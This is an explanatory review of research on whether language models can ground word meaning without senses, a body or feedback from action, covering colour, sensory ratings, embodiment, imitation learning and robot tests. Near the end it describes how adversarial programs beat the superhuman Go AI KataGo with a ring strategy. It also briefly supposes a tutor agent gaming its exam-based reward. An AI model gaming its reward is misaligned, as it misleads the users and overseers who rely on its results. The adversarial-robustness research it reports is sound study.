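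In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a chip's CIELAB coordinates from the vectors of the words people used for it. (Gurnee and Tegmark later did something similar for places and dates.) The formula's score on the real chips exceeded its score on scrambled chips by about 75% of the variance for BERT and ELECTRA. Simple counts of neighbouring words reached 70–72%, so the result is less impressive than it looks beside the τ of 0.26. The test may also be fairly easy, because a chip held back for testing usually has close neighbours in the training set that people named in nearly the same way.

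A model with the right distances would still have to learn which colour or direction is which. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples are enough to teach this. They wrote small grids of 0s containing a single 1 and labelled each grid with the position of the 1, such as "northeast". A prompt might contain labelled examples of north, east and northeast, followed by a grid whose correct label was "south", a word that did not appear in the examples. They also did this with 367 colours written as RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour.

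GPT-3's first answer was right 30% of the time for the eight compass directions, against 13% for random guessing, and 28% of the time for six spatial words such as "left" and "top", against 16% for guessing. For colours, the paper's table gives 23%, although the figure in its text is over 40%. The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Four versions of GPT-2, all much smaller, did little or no better than guessing on the directions and spatial words.

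GPT-3 might have memorised the answers, since tables of RGB codes are common on the web. To test this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds, so that "north" might label east, with every other direction turned to match. They compare this to being lost in the woods. If someone points east and tells you it is north, you will conclude that west is south. GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds (29%, 27% and 21%) as in the real ones. When they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations between them, its scores fell to 8%, 13% and 11%.

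This suggests that GPT-3 was using relations it had learned from text. It also gives some support to Harnad's idea that once some words are directly linked to things, other words can get their meaning from those words. But GPT-3 was still wrong most of the time, and its "world" consisted of digits in a prompt. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that few concepts can be written out this way and that numbers in text are unlikely to capture enough of a real image. Their result is evidence that a text-only model would need few examples to connect its words to things, but it is weaker evidence that the model already has that connection.

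### Similarity judgements in six senses

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. The models received each stimulus as text, such as the code #FF0000 for a colour. Each prompt included three pairs with ratings based on human data. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and computed the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, between these averages and human data.

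| Sense | Stimuli | Reported correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 (GPT-4) |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) |
| Consonants | 16 recorded sounds | 0.57 (GPT-4) |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) |

The human data for pitch and consonants were new, so the models could not have seen them in training. Data from one half of the human participants correlated with data from the other half at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

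The models' ratings for pitch also followed the pattern found in Western listeners, with similarity falling as two tones moved apart but jumping when they were exactly an octave apart. However, any introduction to music theory explains that notes an octave apart sound alike, and GPT-4 cited octaves and frequency ratios when asked to justify its ratings. For consonants it cited the places in the vocal tract where speakers form the sounds, as a linguistics textbook would. The model may therefore have been applying a theory of hearing. That is still knowledge about perception learned from text, which is what Marjieh and colleagues set out to measure. But it may explain why the scores were high for pitch, loudness and colour, which are easy to describe with numbers, and lower for taste and timbre.

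They also asked models and people to name 330 colours using a list of 15 names. Russian has separate everyday words for darker and lighter blue, and GPT-4 distinguished them when prompted in Russian. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned about how Russian speakers use the words. GPT-4's names still matched people's less closely than people's names match each other. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings, its English names scored 0.59 against the human ones, whereas names from an earlier human experiment scored 0.73 to 0.75. One reason is that GPT-4 mainly chose "turquoise" for 46 colours, whereas people did so for 15.

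### From abstract features to movement

Colours and tones are a small part of what people know through their senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words on 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant or arousing a word is, do not involve a specific sense or movement. Six measure how much people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five measure how much they experience it through actions of the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth, torso or head. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

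The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the human participants. The main change was to ask how much "human beings" experience a flower by smelling it, because the models had produced replies objecting that they had no body. The ratings therefore measure the models' knowledge of human experience.

When ratings were averaged over participants, the models agreed closely with people on most of the seven abstract features. For pleasantness, for example, Spearman's ρ was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. Agreement was significantly lower for the senses and for movement. Xu and colleagues then asked whether a model's ratings resemble one person's as closely as another person's do. This comparison is fairer because people also disagree more about some features than others. The table gives the number of features for which there was no credible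 evidence that the model's ratings were less similar to a person's than another person's were.

| Model | Abstract features | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

A third analysis combined all the features of one type to compare distances between words. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles when sight and taste are included. The decline was less even here than in the table. In the two OpenAI models, agreement was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the abstract features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. In the two Google models, agreement was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no significant difference between them.

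Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may write less about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More or better text could solve the first problem but not the second. The study cannot separate the two explanations, because a model without a body can learn about movement only from text.

### What training on images adds

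GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. If images helped, the models trained on them should have the largest advantage on features connected with sight. To test this, Xu and colleagues correlated people's ratings of each feature with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine and close to zero for taste. The strength of this correlation explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

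But these models differ in much more than images, and OpenAI and Google have not published enough about their training to isolate the effect of images. Other results in the same study suggest that something else also contributed. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people about taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other. For GPT-4 the gap was 0.05, although pictures contain no flavours. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, also performed comparably to GPT-4.

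In Marjieh and colleagues' study, GPT-4's correlation with people exceeded the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants. If images had caused the improvement, colour should have improved most, so the researchers attribute the gains to richer training text. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 came closer than GPT-4o, a newer model with more multimodal training, to human ratings of how strongly people experience words through each sense.

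A cleaner comparison pairs a text-only model with a vision-language model, one trained on images and text, built directly on top of it. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote two tests, with more than 1,700 items in total, and gave them to 30 models, including six such pairs.

The first test, SensoryVec, has 349 sets of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passes an item if its vector for "small" is closer to "little" than to "big", so guessing would score 50%. The vision-language models did about as well as their text-only counterparts or worse. BERT scored highest, at 72%, while VisualBERT, its counterpart trained with images, scored 64%. But this test is a doubtful measure of sensory knowledge. Opposites such as "wet" and "dry" appear in very similar sentences, so a model trained on text is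 likely to give them similar vectors even if it can easily describe how they differ. Many failures involved pairs with similar spellings, such as "sugarless" and "sugary".

PerceptualQA, the second test, has 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions with four options each. One asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn.

| Text-only model | Score | Vision-language model built on it | Score |
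|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% |

The average gain was 2.3 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues do not regard as a clear advantage. The vision-language model did better in all four comparisons, so images may have helped slightly. Increasing the text-only Qwen2 model from 7 to 72 billion parameters helped far more.

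The results for separate senses do not fit the idea that models fail where they lack a sense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored 92% on questions about sounds, textures, tastes and smells, while the human participants, seven graduate students, scored 88%. On visual questions it scored 60% and the students 85%, even though it had been trained on images and had no sense of taste. This is probably because the visual questions were harder in a different way. Many of them required working out the result of folding, cutting or rotating a shape, whereas the questions about food mostly required a comparison. Yang and colleagues accept that this may be part of the reason and describe the weakness as one of spatial reasoning.

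Earlier studies also disagreed about whether images help. According to Yang and colleagues, Pezzelle and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained with images matched human judgements of word similarity better than BERT did for concrete words. In the same year, Yun and colleagues found no significant advantage on a range of language tasks, including questions about everyday physics. In a 2024 comparison with recordings of brain activity, only some vision-language models did better than text-only ones.

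These findings are compatible if images mainly teach what things look like. That knowledge would help with ratings of how visual a word is and with similarity between concrete words. It would help much less with rotating a 7, because a captioned photograph does not show what happens when someone turns the object. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that captioned still images mainly convey surface features.

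How central images are to training may also matter. CLIP, which learned by matching images with their captions, had the best SensoryVec score for visual words (75%, compared with BERT's 70%) but scored lower than BERT for the other senses (65%, compared with 75%). Developers of models like LLaVA add images to a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, so the model may have less left to learn from images.

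All these studies test image-trained models only on text, so they don't measure the most obvious benefit of images. A vision-language model can recognize a coconut in a photograph, which Bender and Koller's octopus could not do. Images can therefore link words to things even if they add little to what a model can write about coconuts.

### Newer models and unprompted answers

Most of the models in these studies are now several generations old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words such as "justice". On a rating task with 751 nouns and 14 features, larger models did better, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people.

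The models did much worse on a more open-ended task. In two earlier studies, psychologists had asked people to list whatever came to mind for a word, then sorted the answers into categories. For "art", someone might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or the idea of creativity. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models the same task and compared how often each category came up for each word. The best correlation between a model and people was about 0.37 in one experiment and 0.33 in the other, while the estimated correlations between two groups of people were 0.97 and 0.91. In the first experiment, models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and other inner states. The models resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

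Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models contain information about the sensory and emotional sides of concepts but do not use it as people do. They think larger models and more text are unlikely to change this. The three models they use as their main examples also accept images, so training on images has not removed the difference either.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The human figures compare group averages, and a single person would presumably match the group average less well. Ten runs of one model may be more like one person answering ten times than like ten different people. Developers also train chatbots to give informative answers, which could lead them to favour definitions over feelings, whatever they have learned about "justice".

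Some evidence suggests that models hold sensory information they do not use. In two small Gemma models, sensory ratings were far below the human level. Chlapanis and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features. For most types of rating, including the sensory ones, they found features that correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Strengthening a sensory feature in the smaller model made it list 5.3% more sensory and movement-related properties. A poor rating therefore doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn something, although the researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

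### People who are blind from birth

Studies cited by Xu and colleagues found that people born with little or no sight represent colour concepts, and respond to them, much as sighted people do. This suggests that having a concept doesn't require the matching sense. But Yang and colleagues report that when Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared what blind and sighted adults know about animals, the blind participants had much more difficulty sorting the animals by colour. Yang and colleagues also say that people born blind can learn something about shape, texture and size from descriptions and inference.

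These results may be consistent, because knowing how colours relate to each other is different from knowing the colour of a particular animal. Someone can learn from conversation that orange is between red and yellow without ever hearing what colour a certain animal is, since sighted people rarely mention what everyone they talk to can see. On this reading, the blind participants had the concept of colour but lacked some facts that someone could have told them. So lacking a sense makes some knowledge harder to get, but it does not seem to make the concept impossible to learn.

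The evidence from blind people gives only limited support to the idea that a text-only model could learn about colour in the same way. Blind people can hold an animal, feel its fur and hear it move, so they have other ways to learn much of what sighted people learn by looking. They also have bodies and emotions, and they learn language from people who share their surroundings and correct their mistakes. A text-only model has none of this, although it has read far more than any person could. Blind people's success shows that a person can learn a concept without one of the senses, but nobody has ever learned a language without any senses, so it can't show what would happen in that case.

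## Whether intelligence needs a body or feedback from action

Many critics of language models think that a history of acting on the world matters more than any particular sense, although they disagree about which part of it matters. Discussions of the question often merge three claims:

- Intelligence needs a body, through which a system senses and moves in physical space or in a simulation of it.
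- Intelligence needs interaction with some environment, which could be as abstract as a file system.
- Intelligence needs learning from the results of one's own actions.

A system can satisfy one of these conditions without the others. A factory robot that repeats a fixed program has a body but learns nothing from what it does. A chess program can learn from the results of games against itself without having a body. A coding agent with fixed parameters interacts with the computer it works on, but keeps nothing after the task unless its harness saves notes.

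### World scopes

In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) ranked language-learning systems by how much of the world they learn from. The five levels, which they called "world scopes", are a small curated collection of text, the internet, perception, embodiment and the social world. One of their test questions is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. The table gives the answers they expected at every level except the social one.

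| World scope | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Corpus | These are all nouns for things one can hold |
| Internet | Oranges and baseballs both roll, but the system lacks their texture, firmness and relative size |
| Perception | The system may know which objects deform more easily, but probably misjudges the force involved |
| Embodiment | An orange handles like a baseball because of its weight and texture, but has a peel and is edible like a banana |

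Bisk and colleagues argue for perception because writers leave out what they assume everyone can see. Video supplies some of this, but a system that only watches cannot try anything out. They expected such a system to fail when asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee, because it has never thrown either. They also cite evidence that young children have trouble applying what they learn from books and tablets to solid objects. The social level adds the effects of language on other people. For example, a toddler learns the force of "You're so lame!" partly by saying it to someone.

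Bisk and colleagues also gave a condition for each of the higher levels. A system is not at the perception level if it could succeed without perceiving anything, and not at the social level unless its goals require cooperation with a person. It is not at the embodiment level if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. A simulated robot with a short menu of commands therefore does not qualify, while a coding agent that can write any program might, even without a body. Their use of "embodiment" is closer to open-ended interaction, which they accept can take place in virtual worlds.

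Their expectations about text have not held up well. They took scores on LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, as a sign of diminishing returns because GPT-3 still got about a quarter of the items wrong. But the paper that introduced GPT-3 also reported 86% accuracy when the prompt included worked examples. Chatbots now usually answer the frisbee question sensibly too. As with the bear prompt, this is weak evidence about what text alone can teach, but many people could answer the question without ever having thrown a ceramic plate.

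### Arguments for a body

The strongest form of the claim that intelligence needs a body is about experience. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) argues that humans can perceive the world and act on it only by being bodies, which makes the body the basis of all their experience. This seems true of humans, but it doesn't show that a different kind of system couldn't get the same information another way.

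Tan and Jaiswal (2023) make a more practical case in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. They define AGI as an autonomous machine that equals or surpasses human learning and reasoning across diverse tasks and environments, and they count sensing and moving in a virtual world as embodiment. They argue that even abstract planning depends on physical limits. For example, a route is feasible only if the ceiling is high enough and the floor can bear the load. They also argue that a description is always someone's interpretation. A caption such as "a person smiling" suggests happiness, which the viewer can only guess at. Explaining why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually comes down to other people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm.

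Tan and Jaiswal consider the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics, while AGI is about high-level reasoning. They reply that the same argument could remove vision and language from the definition, and that decades of classical AI showed how much such abstractions leave out. The reply has some force, but their examples do not establish that a body is necessary. An architect can check a route using drawings and load tables. In the banana example, somebody must have eaten bananas, but the system that answers the question can rely on that person's report. If "general" includes physical work, AGI does need a body or something to control, but this follows from the definition.

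Their other argument, about what would convince people, is more persuasive. There is no agreed test for AGI, and the physical world contains complications that test writers leave out. It is random, keeps changing while the system thinks, and never repeats exactly. Children cope with it without being restarted or retrained. Tan and Jaiswal expect that most discerning researchers won't call a system AGI until it has operated a robot successfully for a long time in uncontrolled conditions. That would be good evidence of general ability, but a system could have the ability before it had ever operated a robot.

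Neuroscience provides another argument. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, define a world model by two components, the hidden states of the environment and the rules for how those states change, including in response to the agent's actions. To act on "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile", a robot has to know where the cup is, how to grip it and what would happen if it fell. Animals acquire such models by acting, and humans later attach language to them. Current AI is mostly built in the opposite order. For many models that control robots, developers start with a language model and add images and actions afterwards.

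Pezzulo and colleagues use the brain's navigation system to show why the order might matter. In rats, "place cells" fire when the animal is in a particular place, and "grid cells" fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Together they act as a map that the animal updates as it moves. Some of the same cells respond to particular pitches when a rat must hold down a lever until a changing tone reaches a target. Studies have also found a grid-like signal in people making inferences about the popularity and competence of fictional characters. Abstract thought may therefore reuse circuits that evolved for navigation.

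This is evidence about how evolution produced intelligence, which may not be the only way. The paper also complicates the idea that each animal learns its model by acting. Grid cells can be active before an animal has explored anything. In one experiment, an immobilised worm's neurons kept cycling through the activity patterns for crawling forward, reversing and turning. Organisms apparently inherit much of the structure and then use action to adjust it. A defender of language models could say that training on text plays a similar role to evolution, and that later training on tasks makes the adjustments. Pezzulo and colleagues would reply that a structure built from language is the wrong one to start with. Settling this would require comparing systems trained on text first with systems that learn through action first.

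### Interaction without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence requires interaction with an environment but not a body. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. In their view, language models show that prediction needs no grounding. Motivation does need it, because a system has to rank some states of its environment above others, and correlations among symbols provide no ranking. Understanding causality requires acting and seeing what changes, and learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes and a way to improve them. The environment doesn't have to be physical, since programs have learned chess and Go by trial and error.

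In one thought experiment, an agent on a server can browse the internet, keep files and write its own tools. Someone asks it to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each earns, and puts more effort into the most profitable. A human transfers the money and passes the checks that websites use to keep out bots, but contributes no ideas.

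The example is weakened by the agent's reliance on a human for the steps that need a body. More importantly, the conclusion depends on the four properties chosen to define intelligence. Someone who includes physical intuition in the definition will reach a different conclusion, and Ma and Narayanan accept that other definitions could change the result. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is difficult to build.

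The claim that causality requires interaction needs more support than they give it. The usual argument for it is that watching and acting can give different answers to what looks like the same question. Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, express this by distinguishing the probability of the next state given the current one from its probability given that the agent intervenes, written do(a) for an action a. For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, and people carry umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Then

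P(rain | umbrellas) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9

P(rain | do(umbrellas)) = 0.5.

Umbrellas are evidence of rain, but handing them out does not change the weather. A learner with only a record of umbrellas and rain could not tell whether umbrellas cause rain, but one that handed out umbrellas on random days could soon find out.

Text records which things occur together, but it also includes reports of experiments, in which someone intervened and wrote down the result, and explicit statements about causes, such as that umbrellas don't cause rain. A reader can learn a great deal about causes from other people's actions. The reader has to act when nobody has written the answer down, as with a fault in a program that only one company uses. Yuan and Chua think general intelligence requires a system to choose its own interventions and learn from its wrong predictions. They propose tests for this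 but report no results.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, is difficult to place in this debate. Ma and Narayanan group him with researchers who want agents to learn in physics simulations, while Tan and Jaiswal say his work on world models hardly mentions embodiment. According to van Duijn and colleagues, he holds that language models which generate text one token at a time lack world models in principle. In his 2022 proposal for an alternative, a system learns largely by observation to predict how the world changes, and plans by comparing the predicted results of its options. So he considers the right kind of predictive model more important than a body. But as with grounding, knowing how a language model was trained isn't enough to tell what it contains.

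### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems are running out of useful human data and that future agents will learn mostly from data they generate by acting. Their main example is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

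Much of Silver and Sutton's argument is about where rewards come from. When developers train a chatbot on human ratings, a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, which they call "prejudgement". An expert can read a cake recipe and say whether it looks good, but someone who has eaten the cake knows more. They want agents to learn from signals that follow from their actions, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a fitness coach. Otherwise, they argue, an agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. An agent trained only on the thinking of 5,000 years ago would have attributed physical events to spirits, and people moved past such explanations by testing their ideas against the world.

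Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", and claim only that it is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important areas. They also acknowledge that earlier agents trained by trial and error did not progress from simulators with precise rewards to open-ended problems. They propose to solve this problem with a neural network that chooses which signals to reward, guided by the user's goals and satisfaction. It's unclear how well this would work. For example, a tutor rewarded for exam results may learn to teach only what the exam tests, and a user may not notice for months.

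Another objection is that people don't learn only from rewards. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, points out that we also ask questions, receive explanations and imitate others. A compiler's error message describes what is wrong with a program, and reducing it to a single score would lose most of that information. Silver and Sutton treat people as part of an agent's environment, so they could accept some of this, but they emphasize reward.

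On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton made a stronger criticism of language models. He said that learning continually requires some way to tell what is right during normal interaction with the world, and he doubted that language models have one. This is a reasonable criticism of a chatbot that never finds out whether its advice worked. It is less convincing for a coding agent that can test its program, although the results usually don't change the agent's parameters. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes as an attempt to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

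### Why copying good behaviour can fail

There is a mathematical reason to expect mistakes to compound when a program learns only from recorded behaviour. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying recordings of an expert, who keeps the car near the middle of the road. A small mistake puts the car in a position that isn't in the recordings, so the program is more likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse this for a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost when the learner acts, and J(π\*) is the expected total cost when the expert does. If the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations that the expert meets, then

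J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost could be as high as 100, which means failing at every step. This happens if the learner always gets the first step wrong and cannot recover, even if it would have made the right choice in each of the 99 situations the expert meets after that. Its error rate on the expert's recordings is then only 1 in 100. If the errors are spread evenly and the learner still never recovers, the expected cost is about 37.

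The result changes if we measure the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε.

If the penalty for each mistake is at most 1, the total extra penalty is now at most 1 instead of 100. To get a low error rate in these situations, Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger. The learner first copies the expert's recordings. It then drives, while the expert labels every situation it encounters with the correct action. The method adds these labels to the training data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the process. In their experiments, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

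Correction helps only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, u is about as large as T, and the second guarantee is no better than the first. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, methods such as DAgger cannot improve on plain copying.

Text prediction has the same structure. During training, a language model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer, it continues from its own output. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen of a learner trained to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item. With an error rate of 1%, the learner would be expected to make one mistake in a sequence of 100 items if it always had the correct previous item. By their formula, it can make about 29 when it uses its own outputs instead.

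This argument doesn't depend on having a body, because the theorems apply to a simulated car, a robot or a text generator. The remedy is for the learner to experience the situations its own mistakes lead to. That supports the claim about learning from one's own actions, but only for tasks in which mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations and a better action could repair the damage.

### LeCun's argument about accumulating errors

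LeCun has made a simpler argument in talks since 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.01, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 when n = 100 and about 0.00004 when n = 1,000. He concluded that models which generate text token by token are bound to fail on long answers. The same formula underlies the calculation above. If a learner never recovers from an error, (1 − e)ⁿ is its chance of still being on track after n steps, and adding up its chances of being off track over 100 steps gives the expected cost of 37.

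The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Changing either assumption makes a large difference. Suppose 10% of questions are hard, with an error rate of 10% per token, and the model makes no errors on the rest. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 90% of 100-token answers are correct, because the errors are concentrated in a few answers. Or suppose errors are independent, but a model that has gone wrong notices and repairs the problem with probability r = 0.2 at each step. In the long run, the proportion of time it spends on track is

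r / (r + e) = 0.2 / 0.21 ≈ 0.95,

however long the answer is.

Reasoning models are evidence against the simple version of LeCun's argument. They often write thousands of tokens before answering, and on difficult problems this tends to make them more accurate, partly because they check and revise their work. LeCun's formula predicts that accuracy falls as the output gets longer. However, a model has to notice a mistake to correct it, and it may miss one that looks plausible. Some actions also can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending an email. The formula describes these cases fairly well. Models' success does fall as tasks get longer, although that alone doesn't show that errors accumulate in the way LeCun described.

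### What current systems learn from their actions

Current systems get several kinds of feedback, and most of it has no lasting effect on the model.

| Source of feedback | What the model receives | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Running code or using tools during a task | Output and error messages, usually as text | The text the model reads before its next step |
| Notes saved by the harness | Its own earlier records | The text it reads in later tasks |
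| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | A score for each attempt | The model's parameters, during training |
| Training on human ratings | A score based on people's preferences | The model's parameters, during training |

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers comes closest to what Silver and Sutton want. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each one. If two of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes the two correct solutions more probable, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less probable, with a weight of 0.25 each. The same method works for longer tasks. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that OpenAI trained the version of its o3 model behind Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, with reinforcement learning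 on browsing and reasoning tasks.

This addresses part of the problem that Ross and colleagues identified, because the model trains on its own attempts, including failed ones. But a score contains less information than an expert's correction, and a solution with faulty steps can still get the full reward if its final answer is right. The method also works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, so it helps less with tasks such as giving career advice.

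The argument that language models get no feedback is out of date, but most of them do stop learning once people start using them.

It is unknown whether this feedback improves their grasp of what words mean. An agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it has a link between the word "delete" and the act of deleting that Bender and Koller's octopus never had. But van Duijn and colleagues, writing in October 2026, knew of no test of whether acting changes a model's internal representations of such concepts. They also note that the model has no physical stakes, since its actions cannot hurt it. A useful experiment would train one copy of a model on tasks it performs itself and another on recordings of someone else performing them, then compare how the two represent files and deletion. If there were no difference, the benefit of acting would come from the extra information, which a recording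 can also supply.

### Language models directing robots

Robots test more directly whether a system trained mostly on text and images can cope with physical surroundings. In October 2025, Andon Labs released Butter-Bench, a test in which a language model directs a robot vacuum cleaner around a building. Each task is part of responding to a request to pass the butter. The model has to find the delivered packages, work out which one contains butter, notice if the person who asked has moved, and wait for confirmation that they have taken the butter. The test leaves out gripping and other fine movements, so it measures the model's decisions rather than the robot's hardware.

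The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Models struggled most with planning routes in several stages and understanding the social side of the task. Models trained further to reason about physical tasks did no better. These scores are for models from 2025, which have since been replaced, so the gap may now be different.

The result fits the idea that language models lack something people gain from living in a physical world, but it doesn't identify what that is. The people in the comparison had bodies, a lifetime of practice at finding things in buildings, and better spatial reasoning, which image-trained models also lack when they answer questions on paper. Because the extra training failed, the result is slight evidence against the view that models only need more material about physical tasks. It doesn't show that practice would fail, because reasoning about robots is different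 from controlling one and learning from the results.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to odd strategies

If a lack of feedback caused brittleness, a system with unlimited and perfectly accurate feedback should be robust. Go programs are a good test. In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, learned by playing a huge number of games against itself, each of which ended with a definite result. The board is also KataGo's entire world, so it's hard to argue that the program has no contact with that world.

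In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs could beat it. Its most successful strategy was to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, then gradually surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

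The likely explanation is the same as for copied driving. KataGo makes very few errors in the positions that come up when it plays itself, but good players rarely create rings of this kind, so it had little practice with them. Its opponent deliberately led it into positions where it made errors much more often. Feedback made KataGo reliable only in the situations its training covered. Tan and Jaiswal cite similar results, including game-playing programs that fail after small changes to the game.

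Developers have tried to fix the weakness by giving KataGo more of the relevant feedback. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a 2024 follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same strategy. This suggests that the problem goes beyond a few missing examples. KataGo seems to lack a general rule about when a ring of stones is safe, which a human player could state in a sentence.

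The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the attacking program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, and nobody can play millions of games against a person who never changes. Strong human players might have exploitable habits too. But a person who lost a few games this way would probably notice the pattern and stop falling for it, whereas a program with fixed parameters will keep losing to the same trick. This difference supports Sutton's emphasis on learning that continues during use. KataGo's losses also weaken the brittleness argument about language models, because they show that a system can learn entirely from the results of its own actions and still fail in ways that look absurd to a beginner.

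## Whether models hold a consistent picture of the world

KataGo judges most Go positions better than any human, yet it seems to lack a simple rule about which stones are safe. A system can evidently contain a lot of accurate information about its world without forming a reliable picture of it. Researchers call such an internal picture a world model, but they use the term for findings that vary widely in strength.

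In the weak sense, a language model has a world model if a probe can read the state of the world from its activations. In the strong sense, the parts of that representation must also be consistent with one another. The model must use the representation to produce its answers, and the representation must still work in situations unlike those in training.

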